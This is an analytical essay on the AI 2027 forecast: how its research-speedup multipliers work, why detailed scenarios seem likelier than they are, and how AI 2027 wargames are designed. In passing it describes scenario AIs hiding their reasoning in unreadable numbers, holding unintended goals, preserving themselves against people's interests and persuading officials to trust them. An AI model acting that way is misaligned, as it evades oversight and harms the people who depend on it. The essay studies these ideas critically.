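Once AIs can write code that well, the story's speed depends on how much they accelerate AI research. The team expresses this as an AI R&D progress multiplier, which compares how fast a company's algorithms improve with and without AI help. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The comparison includes everything that takes time, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

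The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. The team attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In June 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, but its supply of chips still grows at the normal rate, so overall progress is about five times as fast as usual.

A multiplier also measures speed relative to the pace of human researchers. Suppose that they have been halving the cost of training a model like GPT-4 every year. If AI then raises the multiplier to 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. This can't continue for long, because researchers run out of improvements. If human researchers alone would have run out after 5 to 10 years, AI reaches the same limit after about 18 to 37 days. By then the cost has halved 5 to 10 times, making the model between 32 and 1,024 times cheaper to train.

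Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast as a company's engineers but would speed up AI research only about fivefold. (The story uses a factor of four.) Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for the results and discuss them. If coding took up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach five by counting further benefits. For example, a company would no longer need to lend its chips to another project while one team writes code.

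The estimate is largely judgement, and the team has since become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. This is one of the main reasons the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or more computing power for training. They then reduced that time using the multiplier.

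| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast median (80 percent range) | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best human researcher, but faster and cheaper | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
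| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

The first step, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, would take humans four years. At five times the normal speed it would take nearly 10 months, and at 25 times about two months. The AIs improve during this step, so the speed rises gradually from 5 to 25 times normal, and the simulation gives a median of just under four months. The simulation also includes a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time.

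The three human-only estimates add up to 118 years. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* also draws attention to this century of human work. The multipliers shorten it to about one year, so the forecast depends heavily on the higher multipliers, and nobody has observed an AI research team sped up that much. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier of 25 mostly on asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

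Another commentary, *When Decades Become Days*, works out what a 2,500-fold speedup could require. AIs might choose experiments 10 times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 1/25 as much computing power per experiment. Together these give 2,500 (10 × 5 × 2 × 25), but each would be a remarkable achievement.

The last step also takes only a month in the story, but the forecast medians are five months apart. The forecast assumes that computing power for training stays fixed, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who read only the story would not guess that the forecast's 80 percent range for superintelligence extends beyond 2100.

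### Why the text through 2026 is better grounded

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark results. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post on the team's blog, defends extending straight lines on graphs as a good way to start a forecast. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development enough from 2027 onwards that progress departs from those trends, and the team had to guess by how much.

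Errors in the multiplier also have larger effects later in the scenario. If OpenBrain's multiplier in 2026 were 1.25 instead of 1.5, a year's work would produce three months less progress than the writers expected. If it were 5 instead of 10 in mid-2027, a year at that rate would produce five years less. Slower progress would then delay the better AIs that were supposed to raise the multiplier further. This helps explain why the team gave its estimate of the pace of 2027 a fivefold margin in either direction.

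Once its story reaches October 2027, AI 2027 relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most areas. It compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario still describes specific moves, because a story that ended with "the AI finds a way to win" would have lost much of its value.

### How the narrative marks uncertainty

Roughly 100 footnotes qualify the story up to the branch point without interrupting it, and expandable boxes explain the main assumptions. One of the most useful boxes covers how AIs reason. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's models stop thinking mostly in written English and start using long lists of numbers that people can't read. According to the box, this may not happen, and if AIs kept reasoning in English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more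 optimistic. But the box gives no probability for the switch, and neither ending shows what would happen if AIs had kept reasoning in English all along.

OpenBrain is fictional because the team didn't want to single out a real company. The story still assumes that one company leads, with its competitors three to nine months behind. Dean expects the two or three largest AI companies to each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so they could plausibly be level. If they were, a company that paused to investigate its AI could fall behind an American rival within weeks, which would change the decision the committee has to vote on.

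The boxes and supplements also deal with uncertainties one at a time, although many are linked. Lifland told Filan that the date of the superhuman coder is closely related to the speed of what follows. If the coder arrives early, AI progress needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the later steps will probably be quick too, whereas they will probably be slow if it arrives late. A reader who thinks that AI 2027 is four years too early therefore can't just change the dates. By 2031 the United States will have a different president, China may have more chips of its own, and the decisions that OpenBrain rushes through in one year might be spread over five.

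## Judging how likely a detailed narrative is

AI 2027 is its authors' best guess, but they don't expect it to come true as written. A detailed story can't be more likely than any single part of it. Lifland remembers the team thinking that the goals the story gives Agent-4 were only 10 or 20 percent likely. If so, the whole story is at most 20 percent likely, however likely the rest of it is.

### How detail lowers probability

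The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. A longer story works the same way:

P(story) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

None of these factors can be greater than 1, so adding an event to the story can lower its probability but can't raise it.

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening whatever happens to the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The writer should still expect eight of the ten to happen, and there is an 88 percent chance that at least seven will. A writer can therefore be right about most steps and still be very likely to get at least one wrong.

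Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's events gives the probability of the whole scenario only if each one is conditional on the events before it. For example, a reader might think that a superhuman coder by March 2027 is 10 percent likely and that superintelligence by the end of that year is 5 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, but superintelligence in 2027 is much more likely if the coder already exists in March. If its probability in that case is 40 percent, the chance of both is 4 percent, eight times as high.

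For the same reason, a critic can't make a story less likely by dividing it into more steps. China's theft of Agent-2 could be one step with a chance of about 50 percent, or three steps (China tries, its hackers get in, they get the weights out) with a chance of 80 percent each, and the product is about the same. Adding content to the story, such as the claim that the theft happens in February 2027, does lower its probability.

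### When the steps share a cause

In a real scenario, the steps usually depend on some of the same things. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "fast" or "slow" for AI. Each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance in the fast world and a 65 percent chance in the slow world. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the chance that all ten happen is now about 31 percent, the average of 0.95¹⁰ (60 percent) and 0.65¹⁰ (1 percent).

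| | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each step | 80% | 80% |
| Number of steps expected to happen | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that all ten happen | 11% | 31% |
| Chance that at least seven happen | 88% | 76% |
| Chance that five or fewer happen | 3% | 12% |

The shared cause makes a perfect match almost three times as likely and a bad miss about four times as likely. An author who defends a long story by saying its steps are linked has to accept both effects.

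Because the steps are linked, people can also use the early ones to judge how likely the later ones are. If the first five steps happen, the world is probably the fast one, and the chance that the other five will all follow is 69 percent. If the steps were independent, that chance would be 33 percent. If the first step fails, the chance of being in the fast world drops from 50 to 12.5 percent, and the chance of each later step drops to 69 percent.

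In AI 2027, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is how hard it is to automate AI research. If it turns out to be easy, the superhuman coder, the rapid progress that follows and the alarm in Washington all become more likely. Other details have little to do with it. For instance, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, although Kokotajlo says in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the team wasn't confident he would even run. He also recalls an early draft in which California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed. The bill didn't become law, and the team changed the story before publication. Details like these make the story less likely to come true exactly as written, but readers learn little about AI from them.

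### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Readers often find a story more likely when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone.

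When the wording made clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist, 57 percent of another 75 students still rated the combination as more likely. This suggests that the mistake didn't arise only from students taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Training in statistics helped, though 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. More recently, Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a later version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 participants and again found the effect.

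Linda's job doesn't cause her politics, whereas a scenario consists mostly of causes and effects. Tversky and Kahneman found that a causal link can produce the error too. They told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the person over 55 was a different man, Mr G. Each fact was as common as before, but the two were now unrelated, and the error rate fell to 29 percent.

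They then tried predictions. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983, showing each student only one version of a question. The average estimate for a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people was 2.2 percent. For an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, it was 3.1 percent. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

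That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14 percent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47 percent that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

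A more charitable explanation is that those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. Their higher estimate would then be reasonable, and the first group's too low. Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself, and Tversky and Kahneman keep the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two events directly. But this explanation doesn't help readers of scenarios much, because a good story can teach them about a real possibility and also make it seem likelier than it is, and they have no easy way to separate the two effects.

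Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but warned that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading".

One partial remedy is to ask about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. People make far fewer conjunction errors when asked how many cases out of 100 fit a description, although psychologists disagree about why and about how much of the error remains. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 ways the next few years might go and ask how many contain a superhuman coder by March 2027, then how many of those also have China stealing a leading model, and so on. The count cannot rise as events are added, which is easier to notice when counting than when reading a story.

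### Weak links and anchors

Readers may also overestimate the likelihood of a long chain of events when each step seems likely. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine the situation leading to it. From informal observation, they thought that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. If so, readers will find a story with twenty steps at 95 percent each more plausible than one with two steps at 70 percent each, even though the long story has a 36 percent chance of coming true and the short one has a 49 percent chance.

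They also hypothesized, while noting that this still needed research, that people who judge by imagining overrate stories with dramatic turning points and underrate outcomes that come about through slow, small changes. Such people would also overrate an event with one plausible path to it, compared with an event that could happen in many unlikely ways. AI 2027 has a theft, a leak to the press and a committee vote. It would be harder to picture or remember a story in which superintelligence arrives four years later because of power shortages, cautious customers and a series of disappointing training runs.

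Their main experiment was about the past. Two groups of about 60 students read that a Mr Jones had died when a truck hit his car at a junction, and completed his family's thought, "If only…". Students mostly changed his route, the time he left work, his decision to brake at an amber light, or the truck driver's presence. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The students changed decisions and unusual events but didn't simply shift a quantity. If people treat the future the same way, reviewers of a scenario will ask what happens if the President nationalises the company, but may not think to ask what happens if every step takes 40 percent longer.

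People also misjudge chains because they start from a number they have just seen and don't adjust it enough, which psychologists call anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an earlier paper by the same two psychologists, reports a study in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

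Anchoring could explain why people overestimate the probability of long chains of events. In another study described there, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, which had a 48 percent chance of winning, over the single draw, which had a 50 percent chance. They seem to have started from 90 percent and not adjusted down far enough. A reader who finds each step of a scenario convincing starts from a similarly high number.

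The probability ranges that forecasters publish beside a story may have the same problem. When people in such studies gave a range they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, the answer fell outside it about 30 percent of the time. They seem to have started from their best guess and moved too little in each direction. AI 2027's supplements give wide ranges, but the people who set them already had a date in mind.

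### What writing a story does to its writer

A reader spends a few hours with a scenario, but its authors may spend more than a year on it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than did students who had imagined Ford winning.

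In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. The effect may be stronger for a single memorable event than for a running total. Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

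A later review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), confirmed the general pattern. It proposed that people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming it is true and then checking how well the evidence fits. Any task that makes people do this, it argued, will raise their confidence that the thing is true. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did much the same when they wrote AI 2027 one period at a time.

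The AI Futures Project knows about this risk and names the simulation heuristic in a footnote to its essay on testing policies with scenarios. The students in these experiments weren't experts, though, and they imagined an outcome briefly, without looking for reasons to doubt it. Professional forecasters who spend a year on a story also find problems with it, as the AI 2027 team did when it scrapped its early drafts. Nobody has measured whether imagining the story raised the team's confidence in it more than finding problems reduced that confidence.

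Writing several scenarios should make any one of them less compelling. But if imagining a future makes it seem more likely, a team that writes five may overestimate all five. Suppose it assigns them probabilities of 30, 25, 25, 20 and 20 percent. These add up to 120 percent, so at least one is too high if no two of the scenarios can both happen. The total should be well below 100 percent, because the set leaves out most possible futures. A team has to check this total if it wants to publish probabilities, but not if it only wants to open its readers' minds.

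### The most likely year and the median year

The title of AI 2027 raises a similar problem with a single number, because the most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median. An invented forecast for AGI shows how:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
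| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

In this forecast, AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the median is 2030, and there is a 75 percent chance that it arrives after 2027 or never. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an event can't happen before today but could happen decades from now.

The forecaster in the table could honestly call a story set in 2027 a best guess, since any other single year would be less likely. Readers can easily take that to mean that AGI will probably arrive in 2027. But a typical case can be rare if it is defined as narrowly as a single year. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 Stanford students which was more representative of the university's women, weighing 124 to 125 pounds or weighing more than 135, and 68 percent chose the narrow range. When they asked another 102 students which group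 was larger, 78 percent correctly chose the women over 135 pounds.

At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, one year after the date in the title, and Lifland's was 2031, four years after it. The journalists who read the title as the date the authors expected therefore misrepresented Lifland more than Kokotajlo. Readers also couldn't tell from the title that the two lead forecasters disagreed by three years.

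### The objection that too many things have to go right

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that retells the Istanbul experiment, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The AI 2027 scenario contains many such details, and the interviewer Jasmine Sun raised the usual objection with Kokotajlo, that the near-term predictions sound reasonable but multiplying all the probabilities up to 2027 gives a very small result.

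The objection is more useful when critics say which steps they doubt. The reviewer of AI 2027 in Inference Magazine agrees that coding agents will improve very quickly, but thinks a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035. The reviewer also thinks it would make AI research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, not five times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The reviewer doubts that the leading company could afford to devote more than 80 percent of its computing power to research. In the story, its annual revenue reaches $120 billion by mid-2027, whereas OpenAI at the time expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. The reviewer also finds it unrealistic that American leaders would be jubilant about a decisive lead over China, because losing deterrence would frighten both governments.

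If each of these four disputed claims had an even chance given the earlier ones, all four would hold only about 6 percent of the time. But the first three are linked. As the reviewer points out, a company whose AI automates less work earns less, so it buys less computing power, runs fewer experiments and improves its AI more slowly. Someone who is wrong about one of these claims will probably be wrong about the others in the same direction. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were unrelated would make the story look less likely than it is, and would hide how much of the plot fails if AI turns out to be less useful for research than the authors think. The fourth claim, about how governments would behave, is more independent, so a reader could accept all the technical claims and still reject the ending.

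The review also describes uncertainty that the story's dates don't show, because the story can include only one duration for each step. After an AI matches the best humans on a set of research tasks, it still needs several more abilities to become a superhuman coder. Lifland's 80 percent range for the time needed to acquire one of them was two weeks to 18 months, and his range for becoming fast and cheap enough was one month to four years.

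### What would count as resemblance

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Sun that each added claim makes the scenario less likely and that the chance of it literally happening is extremely small. He argues that the real future will still be broadly similar to the story, and that people learn from working through it. He also hopes that other writers will add more branches, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. His team held a contest to encourage this, but it attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

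The first half of that reply is reasonable. In the example with ten independent steps, the chance of all ten coming true was 11 percent, but the chance of at least seven coming true was 88 percent. But it's hard to test a claim of broad similarity unless somebody says beforehand what would count as similar. The story will almost certainly fail if events have to happen in the right months, and almost certainly pass if it only has to be true that AI improves quickly, companies race, and the United States and China compete over chips. Most other scenarios would pass that looser test too, including many by people who think AI 2027 is wrong.

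A fair standard would judge only the claims that the argument depends on. These might be that AI takes over nearly all AI research, that superintelligence follows within about a year, that the AI has goals its developers didn't intend, and that the people in charge continue despite warnings. The years, the names and the presidential election would be left out. These four claims together are much more likely than the full story, but all four still have to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is 41 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, it is 13 percent. Separating the claims also lets a reader who disagrees identify which probability they would change.

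Counting matches would be a poor way to apply this standard, because some events matter far more than others. If the list of events stopped at AI 2027's branch point, the two endings would get the same score, although humanity dies in one and survives in the other. A real future could match nine-tenths of the story and differ only in that the AI had the goals its developers wanted, and that future would offer little support for AI 2027's main warning.

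Some matches between the story and events are also stronger evidence than others. Suppose the authors gave an event a 90 percent chance and their critics gave it 85 percent. If the event happens, it hardly favours either side. If the authors gave it 60 percent and the critics 10, the event would be six times as likely if the authors were right than if the critics were. Comparing the story with events therefore requires knowing what the people who disagreed would have predicted, as well as scoring how close each prediction came.

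A low probability for the story doesn't imply a low probability for its ending. If 100 different stories each had a 0.1 percent chance and all ended with people losing control of AI, that ending would have a 10 percent chance, even though each story would look far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios draw attention to outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, and away from equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Good endings can also happen in several ways. People could keep control because training works better than expected, because progress stalls, or because an early accident frightens governments into acting, and a single hopeful ending describes at most one of these.

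## Designing and running a wargame on the narrative

AI 2027's argument depends on four claims. Only one, that those in charge continue despite warnings, is mainly about people's decisions. A dozen people in a wargame can try out what a president, a chief executive and a rival government might do if AI improved as fast as the scenario describes, though they can't discover how fast it will improve.

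The designer of such a wargame has to choose the question, the starting moment, the roles, the length of a round, the method of adjudication and the form of the debrief. Each choice settles some things in advance and leaves others to the players. The AI Futures Project designed a roughly four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, set in the story of AI 2027.

### The question

Avin and colleagues advise designers to decide first whether the game is for training, education, exploring futures or a mixture of these. A game for training officials can steer them towards situations they ought to practise, but one that tests a narrative has to let players depart from it.

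The question for a wargame should be about somebody's choice, such as whether the President will leave the leading company alone once it has a superhuman coder, because a player can face the President's options and pick one. A game doesn't suit a question like whether a company will have a superhuman coder by 2027, because the players can only repeat what they already believed.

A designer who has chosen a question can more easily see what the game can safely hold fixed. If the question is about the President, the designer can fix the speed of AI progress. The result then shows what one player in the President's position did, given that rate of progress.

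The AI Futures Project uses its wargame to inform its thinking about how AGI might arrive, and reports that many participants found it useful for the same reason. Participants have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. A purpose this broad suits such a mixed group, but makes it harder to tell afterwards whether a game contradicted the narrative, unless somebody wrote down beforehand what would count as a contradiction.

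### The starting moment

The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own version. Inside the company, AI is already speeding up research considerably. (In the story itself, China stole the earlier Agent-2, so the people playing China start somewhat closer to the Americans than the fictional Chinese leaders do.)

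The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that the team feels is anything like a robust prediction. The team thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automated research engineering. It also thought no AI company would soon be secure enough to stop China, and that the race was getting closer. It expected major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

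The writers could mostly extend trends up to that date. After it, the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another, and players can help with that. "Robust" has to describe the situation, not the date, because the team's own forecasts put the superhuman coder later than the story does.

A game that starts in April 2027 also can't test earlier events, such as whether a real president would have taken over the company in 2026 or whether its security would have held. A designer who doubts the narrative's assumptions about these events could start in mid-2026, when Chinese intelligence is still deciding when to steal a model, and let the company spend money on security. If each half-hour round covers two months, this would add about five rounds, or two and a half hours, before the players reach the superhuman coder.

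Starting the game late in the story favours fast moves. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, eight months after the game begins. In that time, a player can order a cyberattack but can hardly develop the technology needed to verify a treaty. If governments in these games rarely reach a robust agreement, the designer's choice of start date may be one reason.

The game's opening date has since moved nine months later. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a 2026 notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance about a session of the AI Futures game, gives the date as January 2028. By then in the scenario, a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The players still take over just after the company has automated much of its own work.

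### The roles

The AI researcher Steven Adler has described a session with about a dozen people, led by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. He sat opposite the President and the President's chief of staff. Next to him was a man who represented the entire AI safety community on his own. (Adler knew the project already, and the writers of AI 2027 thank him for commenting on the text.)

When one player represents thousands of people, the game can't show disagreements among them. The real AI safety community includes researchers who work inside AI companies and campaigners who want to shut those companies down, but the player has to choose a single position for all of them. Dividing an organisation between players lets its internal disagreements play out. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance listed the leading company's executives and its safety team as separate roles,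 alongside the US government, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The executives and safety team could therefore argue about whether to release a model, and AI 2027's ending depends on a similar argument.

If nobody plays an actor, it does only what the facilitator thinks it would do. The Montréal list has one leading AI company. Unless somebody plays a second American company, the game keeps the story's assumption that one company is clearly ahead, and no player has a reason to challenge it. The exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* have an even narrower range of roles, because the players all advise one American president during a crisis.

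The designer also has to find people who know something about the roles they will play. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but fewer knew this about the head of an AI lab. In some of their early games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to work out the role. For a dozen players, these meetings would take three to six hours, which is about as long as the AI Futures exercise or longer.

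Even a well-informed player's view of the situation will depend partly on their role. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people who received the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. This helps explain why a game can produce moves that a single team of writers missed. It also means that a player's strong conviction about a move may come as much from the role as from insight into the actor.

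### What the players try to do

According to the Montréal notice, each participant should act as their actor realistically would, given what that actor knows and wants, and the aim is to build "the most plausible branch of the future we can". This fits a best-guess narrative, but if a dozen players each make the most likely move, the game will produce too few strange events. Lifland thinks AI 2027 also has too few.

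As a rule of thumb, Avin and colleagues told players of their free-form games that about one action in ten should be one they thought had only a 10 percent chance of being taken. If ten players each make one move in each of six rounds, about six of the 60 moves would be unlikely. Such a game is probably closer to how real governments behave over a year than a game with no unlikely moves.

Another difficulty is that players who have read the story may repeat its choices. The Montréal notice recommends the AI 2027 website as background reading, which saves the facilitator a long explanation. But a player who has just read that the President leaves OpenBrain alone may be inclined to do the same. A designer who wants an independent test could give players a two-page description of the world in April 2027 and withhold the rest of the plot.

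### Playing the AI

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine whether it shared human values or was misaligned. The result was bad for humanity. His AI wasn't evil, but it would preserve itself if that conflicted with doing what was right for people.

Rolling dice is a sensible way to set the AI's goals, since players could not work out by negotiation what goals a training process would produce. Dice also let the same game begin from different assumptions about alignment. But the share of games with a misaligned AI then depends on the table the designers wrote for the dice. If they gave misalignment four faces out of six, about two-thirds of games will have a misaligned AI, whatever the real-world risk is. The game can still test whether the humans notice the misalignment and how they respond if they do.

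A human player also can't plan as well as a superintelligence. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's, and the gap widens with every round. The facilitator could make up for this by letting the AI succeed with a vague plan, such as persuading the President's advisers to trust it, but then the facilitator's opinion of how persuasive a superintelligence would be decides much of the game. If the facilitator instead demands a detailed plan, the player's own ability limits how dangerous the AI can be. This is less of a problem in the early rounds, when the AI is roughly as capable as a very good expert.

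### The length of a round

Each round of Adler's session took 30 minutes and covered a few months of the story. The Montréal notice gives a range of one to three months per round. A four-hour session with time for six two-month rounds would cover a year, and the President would have about four turns before the story's date for superintelligence.

Players cannot react to an event until the round ends. In AI 2027, the leak and the committee's vote could both fall within one two-month round, and a player who learned of the leak at the end of that round would be too late to influence the vote. Weekly rounds would solve this, but eight months would take about 35 of them, or more than 17 hours of play. A facilitator can compromise by using three-month rounds when little is happening and one-month rounds in a crisis.

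Time at the table is also short. If each of 12 players takes two minutes to describe a move, only six of the 30 minutes are left for negotiation. Hurried players forget options, and some of their mistakes are realistic because real officials in a crisis might make them too. Other mistakes happen only because a player who runs a large organisation in the story has no staff at the table.

Avin and colleagues' free-form games used turns of one or two years, long enough for an election or a treaty negotiation. However, AI 2027's entire progression from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would fit into one turn, so that format couldn't test the decisions the story depends on.

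### Deciding what the moves lead to

In the Montréal version, the facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, decides what happens when players contest an action, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. This is close to what Verdy du Vernois proposed in 1876, and it lets players try anything they can describe.

The facilitator's beliefs also affect the result. Avin and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their free-form games by keeping up with AI research. It is more serious when the facilitator is on the team that wrote the story. Suppose a player representing China tries to sabotage OpenBrain's largest datacentre. If the attempt would really work 40 percent of the time but the facilitator puts the odds at 10 percent, the story will survive more often than it should. A facilitator can reduce this risk by announcing the odds before rolling and letting players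 with relevant knowledge object, while somebody records the odds and any objections.

The designers of Adler's session also decided in advance that the AI's abilities would grow as fast as they do in AI 2027. This keeps the game close to the story, and the facilitator doesn't have to invent a theory of AI research during the session. But the players can't discover that research is harder to automate than the writers think, so a game that ends in superintelligence isn't evidence that superintelligence would come within a year.

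Some designers hand adjudication to an AI. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, built a game for a retreat in which five teams play in a world inspired by AI 2027. The teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them together and narrates what follows. The game has no dice, and its designers promise "no luck". An AI can process five sets of orders faster than a person, but it too has to judge what would work. Without dice, a strategy with a 60 percent chance of success may succeed every time, even though the outcome would be uncertain in the world being modelled.

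In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project looked for a developer to build an online version of its wargame in which language models could play the other characters, so that nobody from the team would have to facilitate. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play. That would teach far more people than a four-hour session for 14. But if a model plays China, the game tests what the model has learned about China, and no expert is present to do something unexpected.

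### Intelligence Rising's rules

In Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of Avin's role-plays, rules determine much more of what happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues call it a "scenario exploration exercise about possible AI futures", so it doesn't have to stay close to any one story. According to CSER, it has gone through five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

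*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's slides for players, explains one version of the game. Teams play the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) or the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A game lasts four to six rounds of about half an hour each.

In every round, a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its AI researchers, called "talent", to projects. Some projects develop new technologies. Others turn a technology into a product or a capability. The technologies form a tree, so a team must complete the earlier ones before attempting those that build on them. Completed projects can strengthen a team. For instance, a general language model gives it one more unit of talent, and an automated propaganda capability raises its soft power by one.

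The facilitator resolves actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with n units succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. One unit gives a 33 percent chance, three give 70 percent and six give 91 percent. Doubling the talent from three units to six adds only 21 percentage points, so a team with six units would on average complete more technologies by splitting its talent between two projects.

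These numbers assume that more researchers help, but with diminishing returns, and that luck matters a good deal. Language models also speed up research by adding talent, but only one unit at a time, whereas in AI 2027 the leading company's research multiplier rises from about 4 to 50 in six months. To play AI 2027 by these rules, a designer would have to let talent multiply, and the dice would hardly matter within a few rounds.

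The rules for winning also build in a theory of politics. A team wins if it safely develops either AGI or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised AIs that could together do the same work. A team also wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if somebody develops either technology without enough safety work. The slides list no victory that all the teams share, so players who cooperate act against part of their incentive. Real leaders may well think this way, but a game with these rules can't show that they do.

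| | AI Futures exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | April 2027 of the story (January 2028 in a later version) | The near future, before transformative AI |
| Pace of AI progress | As in AI 2027 | Depends on where teams put their researchers, and on dice |
| The AI | A player, whose values depend on dice | A technology, safe or unsafe |
| Secrecy | No published limit | At least one of two actions must be public |
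| What players aim for | To act as the real actor would | To win, while avoiding a loss for everyone |
| What it can test best | Choices after a superhuman coder exists | How rivals divide effort between safety, products and research |

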